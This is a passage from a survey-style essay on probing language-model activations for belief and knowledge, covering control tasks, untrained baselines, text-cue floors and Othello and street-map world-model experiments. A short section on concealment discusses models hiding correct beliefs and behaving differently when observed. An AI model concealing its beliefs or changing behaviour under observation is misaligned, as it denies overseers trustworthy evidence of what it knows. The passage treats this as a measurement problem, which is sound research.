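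The accuracy standard fits awkwardly with comparing models by accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it to statements the model should get right, so a high score suggests that the probe has found the right signal. Comparing A and B by accuracy treats the same score as a measure of how much each model knows. When A's probe gets a statement wrong, A may have a false belief or the probe may have misread a true one, and the score doesn't show which. Uniformity would help, because an experimenter could then check the probe on settled facts and apply it unchanged to harder subjects.

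The standards also leave out justification, which philosophers traditionally require for knowledge in addition to true belief. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones but decide against it, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test. So even if both models meet all four standards, "B knows more than A" can mean only that B has more true beliefs.

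### Recent replies to the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards using linear probes with controls. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these findings support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts.

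Moderate coherence is hard to interpret if belief is all or nothing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats coherence as a reference point for measuring departures, which is better suited to comparing models. Two models' truth signals could then differ in how belief-like they are as well as in accuracy. If A's signal is much less coherent than B's, a lower score for A may mean that there is little belief for the probe to detect.

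Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide output, occur across subjects and are fairly coherent, so they can meet the standards for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances shift with the practical stakes.

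An experimenter could vary the stakes and read the probe each time, though Friedman and Duede point out that designing such a dataset would be a research project of its own. A fixed list of bare statements, like the one used for A and B, cannot reveal the difference.

### Realism about probe scores

On a realist view, a probe measures a state that exists whatever the model says, so its score can correct a benchmark result. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes this view of a classifier that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate truths from lies with 94% accuracy. It concludes that a model sometimes answers wrongly even though it can determine the truth. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, the knowledge underlying someone's use of language, from performance, the use itself. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that it may be premature to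 dismiss language models as having only performance. However, the 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not show how accurate the classifier is on the questions the model gets wrong.

Realism is most convincing where a theory predicts in advance what a probe should find. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are called the belief state. The experimenters fed the symbols to ordinary language models and trained linear probes to recover the belief state from the activations.

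Theory also predicts how much better a belief-state probe should do than controls, such as one that assumes the model tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol. Across the 40 processes, the measured advantage followed the predicted one. In one process, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so theory predicts no advantage. If the probe merely exploited incidental differences, we would not expect its advantage to follow these predictions. For facts about geography, though, nobody has a comparable theory of what the activations should contain.

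The hardest case for realism is a signal that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose B's probe is right about 93% of the statements, but B answers only 85% correctly however it is asked, and changing the signal never changes an output. Saying that B knows the remaining 8% would repeat the mistake about V1 and motion. Harding's criteria and Herrmann and Levinstein's standards both avoid this mistake by requiring that the model use the signal, but this means giving up the idea that a probe score can measure knowledge without evidence about behaviour.

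### Instrumentalism about probe scores

An instrumentalist treats a probe score as a summary that is useful only if it predicts behaviour. On the corresponding view of belief, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested language models this way, without looking at activations. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

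They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Each question has its own constants α and β, and each case has its own z. For questions that ask for a probability, the formula instead assumes that the answers scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale. If the model's answers about a case did not reflect a consistent view, a z estimated from some of them would fail to predict the others.

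For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance index (a generalisation of AUROC) of about 0.8 to 0.95. For the most capable models, they stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested them on an area, or a way of posing the decision, that had not been used for fitting. Allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. These results are the best argument for instrumentalism, because the method yields a degree of belief on the same scale for every model, whatever its width or architecture. Weaker models were less predictable, so asking what A believes may be less useful if A is a weaker model. The method also measures consistency, so a model can score well while being consistently wrong.

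In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein justified looking inside a language model by arguing that its behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs, since the model did no long-term planning and could not collect on a bet. This argument has weakened because Smolin and Wilder got informative responses from imaginary bets, and Friedman and Duede note that models now write code and send emails, which gives observers more behaviour to study.

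Concealment is the hardest case for instrumentalism. If a model gives the same wrong answer under every prompt, it may believe that answer, or it may believe the correct one and hide it, and its behaviour fits both explanations equally well. Friedman and Duede, who want behavioural analysis to come first, acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

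One remedy is to compare different kinds of behaviour. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options, then compare the attribute a model says mattered most with what its choices show. But if a model conceals its belief in everything it says and does, only evidence from inside the model could reveal it. A model that gets nearly every true-or-false question wrong must be using information about the correct answers to avoid them, and a probe might help to locate that information.

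Realists who require that the model use the decoded information will therefore agree with instrumentalists who look at enough behaviour about most cases, but the two still differ over what a probe is for. An instrumentalist has no reason to train one if questioning the model predicts its behaviour just as well.

### From "B scores higher" to "B knows more"

On either view, the conclusion that B knows more needs a common scale. Suppose each model has a definite belief about every statement. Let k be the share of these beliefs that are correct, and let r be the share that the probe reads correctly, with misreadings equally likely for correct and incorrect beliefs. The probe's accuracy is then

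s = kr + (1 − k)(1 − r).

The second term counts the false beliefs that the probe misreads, since these also produce the right label. If A is right about 95% of the statements and its probe reads 92% of its beliefs correctly, s is 88%. If B is right about 94% and its probe reads 99% correctly, s is 93%. B leads by five points although it has slightly fewer true beliefs.

An experimenter could estimate r from statements that a model answers correctly under every wording, then solve for k = (s + r − 1) / (2r − 1). This assumes a form of uniformity, that the probe reads beliefs about hard statements as reliably as beliefs about easy ones. It also takes consistently correct answers as evidence of belief, so even a realist would be calibrating the probe against behaviour.

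The type of probe can matter more than any of this. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 to predict which answer the model would finally give on a multiple-choice exam. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy. At the same layer, an attention probe, which learns how to weight different tokens, reached 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%. If a linear probe on another model scored 60%, that model would rank far above DeepSeek-R1, but an attention probe might reverse the order.

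*DirectProbe* (2021) notes that even the optimiser and the starting weights can affect how good a representation seems. It proposes studying all the boundaries that fit the training data instead of training one classifier. Researchers who use Hewitt and colleagues' method to condition both models' probes on the same baseline must still choose which probe to use.

Harding's account explains why there may be no single probe that is fair to both models. Nobody can directly observe how a model's later layers extract information from its activations, so probes stand in for those layers, and a good stand-in for A's layers may be a poor one for B's. Using the same type of probe on both may therefore favour one model, but choosing the best type for each means measuring the two models differently. This problem does not arise if B scores higher than A with every plausible type of probe.

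Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason, so a probe on a bare statement may miss what a model would conclude after reasoning about it.

The probes must also pick out the same property in both models. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers could decode the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, because one maps systematically to the other. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the classifier's labels match the scheme the system uses. B's probe might rely on whether a claim is true and A's on whether people often repeat it. Both would do well on famous facts, so distinguishing the two properties would require testing the probes on popular misconceptions and obscure truths. Where experimenters cannot change one property without the other, Harding allows that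 it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

Finally, there must be evidence that each model uses the decoded signal. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which people in a scanner identified shapes. A classifier could decode the shape's category from two visual regions, but decoding was better on trials that people got right in only one of those regions, which suggests that only that region's signal guided their answers.

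Researchers could run the same check on A and B by comparing each probe's accuracy on statements the model judges correctly with its accuracy on those the model judges wrongly. Ritchie and colleagues warn that a signal can correlate with behaviour only because it correlates with another signal that the brain uses. They find a link to behaviour more promising when a psychological model predicts its details, such as faster responses when activity is further from the classifier's boundary. In a language model, experimenters can also edit the signal directly.

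The edits might change both models' answers to true-or-false questions but only A's summaries. In that case, B's higher score may show that it knows more when answering such questions, but it is no evidence about what B uses when it writes a summary.

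## Control experiments: what a probe scores without the model's help

Model B's probe could reach 93% while using little of what B has learned. The probe might memorise labels, B's architecture might make the words of a statement easy to read even before training, or the wording might reveal the answer. Researchers test these explanations with different control experiments, and a result can pass one and fail another.

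### Memorisation by the probe

The best-known control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a newspaper text with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so blind guessing works about equally well on both tasks.

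No language model could have learned the control task's labels from text. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from the activations and memorising the tag that word had in training, so its accuracy on unseen words is no better than chance. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and a low value means the probe could have scored well on the real task by memorising.

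The table below shows the results for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless the table gives another number.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

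The nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its small lead on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not help, but cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. The two probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear one often labelled words like the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for plurals and names into a category that did not apply.

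In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks," a linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.2% with a selectivity of 26.0, and one on the second layer scored 96.6% with a selectivity of 31.4. The first layer therefore ranks higher on accuracy but lower on selectivity. The paper's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily and use it as a shortcut to the tag.

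The ranking of two models can reverse in the same way. A control task for truth could label every statement about a given city with the same randomly chosen truth value. Suppose A's probe scores 60% on this task and B's scores 75%, which is plausible because B is wider. Selectivity is then 28 points for A and 18 for B, so A ranks first on selectivity even though B's probe is five points more accurate.

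It does not follow that A represents truth better. The reversal in ELMo came almost entirely from the control scores, 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, which measure how easily a probe can identify words. A probe that could have memorised words did not necessarily do so, and conditional probing still put the first layer slightly ahead. The second layer's higher selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt the first layer's lead, but much weaker evidence that the second layer is better. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but on another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, their simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

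Selectivity works best for comparing probes on the same activations, because any difference must then come from the probes. Across models, it can be used to check an accuracy result, but its values aren't on a common scale. If one model scores higher on both accuracy and selectivity, its lead is unlikely to come from probes memorising words. If the two measures favour different models, the comparison is unresolved.

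High selectivity doesn't show that the model learned the property either, although Barez and colleagues describe it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input, and a linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6. Some of this presumably came from the word vectors, but none of it came from anything the network itself had learned.

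### Random labels that test less

Many recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across individual examples. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which probes for the difference between reasoning and memorisation, reports an AUROC of 0.48 after shuffling. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels. As with labels from coin flips, the score should be near chance for a model of any width. This control can expose a procedural mistake, such as scoring a probe on its own training data, but it can't detect a probe that memorises words, because shuffling breaks the link between word and label that such a probe relies on.

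A useful control keeps the link between the labels and a simpler cue, such as position, and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. On average, the probes scored higher in AUROC than the second control by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than position. These gains can't be used to rank the two models, because the labels record each model's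 own successes and the probes therefore had different tasks.

Sometimes the control task is unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the characters in a word, argues that control tasks do not apply when no word appears in both the training and the test set. This is right for whole words, because a probe cannot have memorized a random label for a word outside its training set. Control accuracy would be at chance for every model, so subtracting it could not change a ranking. Splitting A's and B's statements by city likewise makes a control task for cities unnecessary.

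### Structure present before training

An untrained network preserves its input, so a probe may be able to read a good deal from it. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with one they left at its random initial weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word after another. They used nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech and a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With all the labelled data, probes on the untrained LSTM scored only 3 points below probes on the best trained model for parts of speech, and 8 points below for the finer tags.

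When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes 1% of the labels, the best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags, but the untrained network fell below every trained model and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suggest that with enough labels, a probe on the untrained network memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support of this, they found that a probe could identify neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one. The apparent benefit of training therefore depends on the number of labels, so a comparison with an untrained baseline at a single dataset size can mislead. Wieting and Kiela's *No Training Required* (2019) also obtained high accuracy from random encoders, in their case on sentence classification.

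Random networks can also serve as a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. To test a probe score, the experimenter resets the model's weights at random many times, trains a new probe on each random copy, and computes

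p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (1 + number of random copies).

Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, and none of them needs any training. The paper applied the test with 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already linearly available in the vectors for individual tokens. A probe that beats guessing therefore doesn't show that the layers above those vectors learned the information.

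One control experiment on truth probes gave a clearer result. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones and took activations from its twelfth layer as it processed statements about which class an animal belongs to. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. With random weights, the AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a support vector machine (another linear classifier), 0.52 for a nonlinear probe and 0.58 for a mass-mean probe. With the original weights, all four scored 1.0.

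So the probes could not have created the separation on their own, and the information they used must have come from training. Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of training. The experiment supports this for one subject and one layer, which they chose because it suited the trained model. The direction might instead represent another learned property, such as how often an animal and its class appear together in text. Because the trained model scored 1.0, this dataset could not show whether another model does better.

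Each model in a comparison needs its own untrained baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches individual activations and small groups of them for any that respond to a given concept, without training a probe. It ran the same search on randomly initialised versions of three models, using one random seed. The last two columns below are calculated from its scores. "Share of the gap" is the gain divided by the distance from the untrained score to 1.

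| Model | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 | 49% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 | 40% |

Mistral has the highest trained score, but Qwen gained more from training. The paper attributes part of Mistral's advantage to its smaller vocabulary, which makes more structure visible before training. If we divide each model's gain by the room it had left for improvement, Mistral moves narrowly ahead again. An untrained baseline therefore lets us compare how much training added to each model, but only after we choose whether to subtract or divide. Someone who wants to know which model's activations are more useful today has no reason to subtract the part of the score that comes from the architecture.

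### Cues in the input

Trained and untrained networks receive the same text, but training may make cues in the wording easier for a probe to detect. A probe can therefore score much higher on a trained network than on its untrained copy and still detect nothing beyond the wording. The usual check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Beyond Fixed Directions* trains one on word counts, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains one on short sequences of characters.

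Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds this check into the score. Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, I the full input, and O some restricted part or description of the input. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

Here Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains once O is known, and E is the average over inputs. The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the probe's result becomes

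share of headroom recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description allows, and a share of 1 means it extracts everything the input supports.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies of one effect. The input lists each study's result and its sampling variance, which is the noise due to the study's limited size. The true effect also varies between studies, by an amount τ² that the transformer never sees and must infer from how widely the results scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the studies' total precision,

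T = log Σᵢ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

where σᵢ² is the sampling variance of study i. The restricted description O contains the sampling variances alone. Because the data are simulated, Garg could calculate the exact floor and ceiling.

The experiment then tested the transformers on noisier studies than those in their training data. For the largest one, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and its prediction error rose twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the headroom, compared with 78% before. The noisier studies contained less information about τ², and the transformer's activations captured about the same share of it as before.

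The activations provided about 94% of the available gain in both cases. The gain from adding them to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for the same linear predictors also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Conditional probing measures only the gain, so it would have looked like half the information had been lost.

The method helps most with comparisons across datasets, as in this example of one model on two datasets. When two models are tested on the same data, they have the same floor and ceiling, so the model with the higher raw score always has the higher share. The method therefore can't change the order of A and B, but it can show whether their scores lie in a range where the gap could reflect more than cues in the text.

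### Place names and user attributes

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of named places and the dates of people, works and headlines. Garg used counts of two- to four-character sequences to measure how well each name's spelling predicts the same targets. Spelling can help because some names include a state, a borough or a street number. The ceiling is unknown here, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share.

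| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | 7B probe | 70B probe | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

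The 7B model has an R² of 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but the result for historical figures is far less impressive because a probe using spelling alone reaches 0.60. For world and US places, both models score well above the control baseline, so the claim that they encode geography still holds.

For New York City, by contrast, the larger model's lead of 0.14 could come entirely from making borough names and numbers easier to read. The 95% interval for the spelling floor runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the 70B model scores inside it while the 7B model scores below it. The difference between the models' scores is real, but it need not reflect a spatial model of the city, which Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models may form. The 7B model's negative share doesn't mean that it has lost the spelling of the names, because the floor uses the best of several predictors, some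 of them nonlinear, and a linear probe on one vector may extract less from the same letters.

Comparing models by probe accuracy is less informative when a control that doesn't use the model already scores close to 100%. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on the words and character sequences of the same conversations and got 92% to 98%. All four published probe scores fall within the classifier's 95% intervals. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues came from GPT-3.5's writing style rather than from the users it was imitating.

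These conversations were role-plays written to express the attribute, so a text classifier was bound to do well. As Garg points out, its high score therefore doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat has no model of its users. The dataset can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has one, and it can't be used to rank two models either. For education, the headroom above the classifier's score is three points, so a one-point difference between two probes would be a third of it.

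Testing on data from another source can also detect cues. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* tested probes for language proficiency, using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The probes beat the baseline by 0.141 on average when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, and by 0.043 when they came from other collections. Larger models generally did better, but a ranking based on the same-collection test would partly reflect how well each model preserves features specific to a collection.

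### Reasoning type or task format

In the extreme case, a cue matches the label exactly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning and choosing the best explanation. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own style, so the labels for reasoning type and benchmark were the same, and a probe for the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too.

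To distinguish format from reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted its predictions and probed what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The experiment cannot show whether Qwen3-14B reasons in three distinct ways, because each reasoning type is tested by only one benchmark. Removing everything that the benchmark predicts therefore also removes everything that the reasoning type predicts, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did reason in three ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but they did not try this.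 They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options, although it should reach 67%, because one benchmark has two options and the others have four.

They also looked for evidence outside the probe. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, slightly more than chance, and pushing activations from one type towards another helped no more than pushing them in random directions. The second test used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

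Their warning holds even though their main experiment does not prove the claim in their title. A perfect score on this dataset is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning. If another model scored 95%, the five-point gap might mean only that the benchmarks are easier to tell apart in Qwen3-14B's representations. No later adjustment can fix this. Researchers would need problems of all three types in the same format, or several benchmarks per type so that they could train the probe on some benchmarks and test it on the others.

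### Who chooses the floor?

An obvious objection to Garg's method is that someone has to decide what goes into the floor, and the more it includes, the worse any probe looks. This decision is harder for language models than for the simulated studies, where the sampling variances are a natural choice. A classifier with enough knowledge could match any probe from the text alone, so if the floor came from another large language model, the probe might not beat it. A text floor therefore measures what a particular kind of limited classifier can extract from the text, not all the information the text contains, and choosing that classifier is a matter of judgement.

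Garg proposes choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores and, where no single choice is natural, reporting a series of increasingly rich floors. In a test on chemical data, the target was an orbital energy, a property of a molecule's electrons. The simplest floor used only the molecule's composition and charge, and the richest added several physical properties. Moving from the simplest to the richest raised the floor from 0.378 to 0.391 and lowered the share recovered from 71% to 69%, so the choice made little difference. It mattered much more for one probe on an Othello-playing model, where a richer floor cut the share from 72% to 45%. Reporting the series shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of floor, although that choice still requires judgement.

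B ranks above A under any shared floor, but the size of its apparent lead depends heavily on which floor is used, as the following figures show for a ceiling of 100%.

| Floor | Share for A (88%) | Share for B (93%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 76% | 86% |
| 85% | 20% | 53% |
| 90% | −20% | 30% |

If the floor is guessing, models A and B look similar. If the floor is a probe on the text alone that scores 85%, B's gain over it is more than twice A's, and if that probe scores 90%, only B beats it. A claim such as "B encodes twice as much as A" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the floor.

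If the probes are meant to measure what the models know about geography, the baseline should include every cue that someone ignorant of geography could use, such as the length of the statement, the word "not" and the labels of similar statements in the training set. If that baseline scored 90%, only B's probe would have found anything beyond these cues, though A might still know as much geography in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

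## Models of games and maps, where the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly how much geography model A has learned, so nobody can tell whether its probe score of 88% is too high or too low. In a board game, the list of moves determines the position, so an experimenter can label every square correctly and knows that a perfect score is possible. The experimenter can also compare the probe's score with other evidence of the same knowledge, such as whether the model plays legal moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) uses chess and Othello partly because a property such as "there is a knight on e3" has a formal definition, unlike "true".

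### One Othello board, two sets of labels

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, which flips every opposing disc caught in a straight line between the new disc and another of theirs. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves shows who played where, but not directly who holds each square now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next legal move in Othello from the moves so far. It has eight layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the board or the rules. Most later studies used the version trained on games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to learn, and there are far too many possible games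 to memorise.

They then trained a separate nonlinear probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that these probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes had error rates of 21% to 24%, little better than the nonlinear probes on the untrained copy. This suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

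Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this representation. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probes decoded a slightly different board, then let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the input moves were unchanged.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each square as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes decoded the board state accurately. Editing the network's representation of the board also became simpler, because adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough.

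The following table shows why the labels make such a difference.

| Player to move | Square holds | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | theirs | black |

If the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is, the disc's colour is the exclusive-or of the two facts. No weighted sum of them gives the colour, just as with truth and the word "not" in the two-bit example.

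A linear probe for black and white can detect which squares are empty even if it cannot tell the colours apart. About 46% of the squares in Garg's test were empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. Garg's linear probe scored 74%. Nearly all of that accuracy could come from detecting which squares have been played on, which can be read directly from the list of moves.

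Garg also calculated a floor from a summary of the moves that records who placed each disc and how long ago, but not which discs changed colour. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With the first set of labels, the linear probe does worse than a summary that ignores the central rule of the game. With the second, it recovers 92% of the headroom, which can be filled only by accounting for the flips. Both rows use the same network and games. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than the original study used, which may be why the nonlinear probe for black and white reached only 0.89.

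A low linear score can therefore mean that the experimenter chose labels that don't match how the model stores the information. Suppose a second Othello model stored colours as black and white. It would beat Othello-GPT by about 25 points on the black-and-white labels and lose by about 25 points on the other set, although both models represented the whole board. Model A could score lower than model B on truth for a similar reason, for instance if A stored whether a statement agrees with the text before it. Researchers knew that a perfect score was possible in Othello, so a score of 76% gave them a reason to look for better labels. They don't know whether a perfect score is possible for truth, so a score of 88% doesn't give them the same reason.

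### Street maps, compression and distinction

Knowing a game or a city requires knowing what can happen next as well as the current position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training sequence names a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the compass directions between them, such as "north" or "east". The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

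The first of three training sets contained the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contained shortest paths computed after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic. The third contained routes that wandered at random.

All the trained models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 squares each to show that this may reveal little about what a model has learned. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

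Vafa and colleagues' own methods test the model on sequences of several steps. They treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. In the map, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, once redundant states are merged, any two states have at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them. The model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold ε, which they set at 1%.

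Sequence compression tests a model on pairs of routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. The experimenters sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after the first route. The pair scored 1 if the model also accepted all 30 after the second route, and 0 otherwise.

Sequence distinction concerns two routes that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. The boundary between the states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Suppose a driver at q₁ can go north and then east, while a driver at q₂ can go north but then finds no street to the east. "North, east" belongs to the boundary, and the model should accept it after the first route and reject it after the second. The main score is

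distinction recall = (boundary continuations the model accepts after route 1 and rejects after route 2) / (all boundary continuations).

The model's boundary is the set of continuations that it accepts after a route to q₁ and rejects after a route to q₂. Distinction precision is the share of these continuations that are actually legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's last layer to predict the current intersection. They also tested the models with detours, replacing some of a model's chosen turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still produced a valid route to the destination.

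| Training routes | Width | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 768 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1,600 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1,600 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

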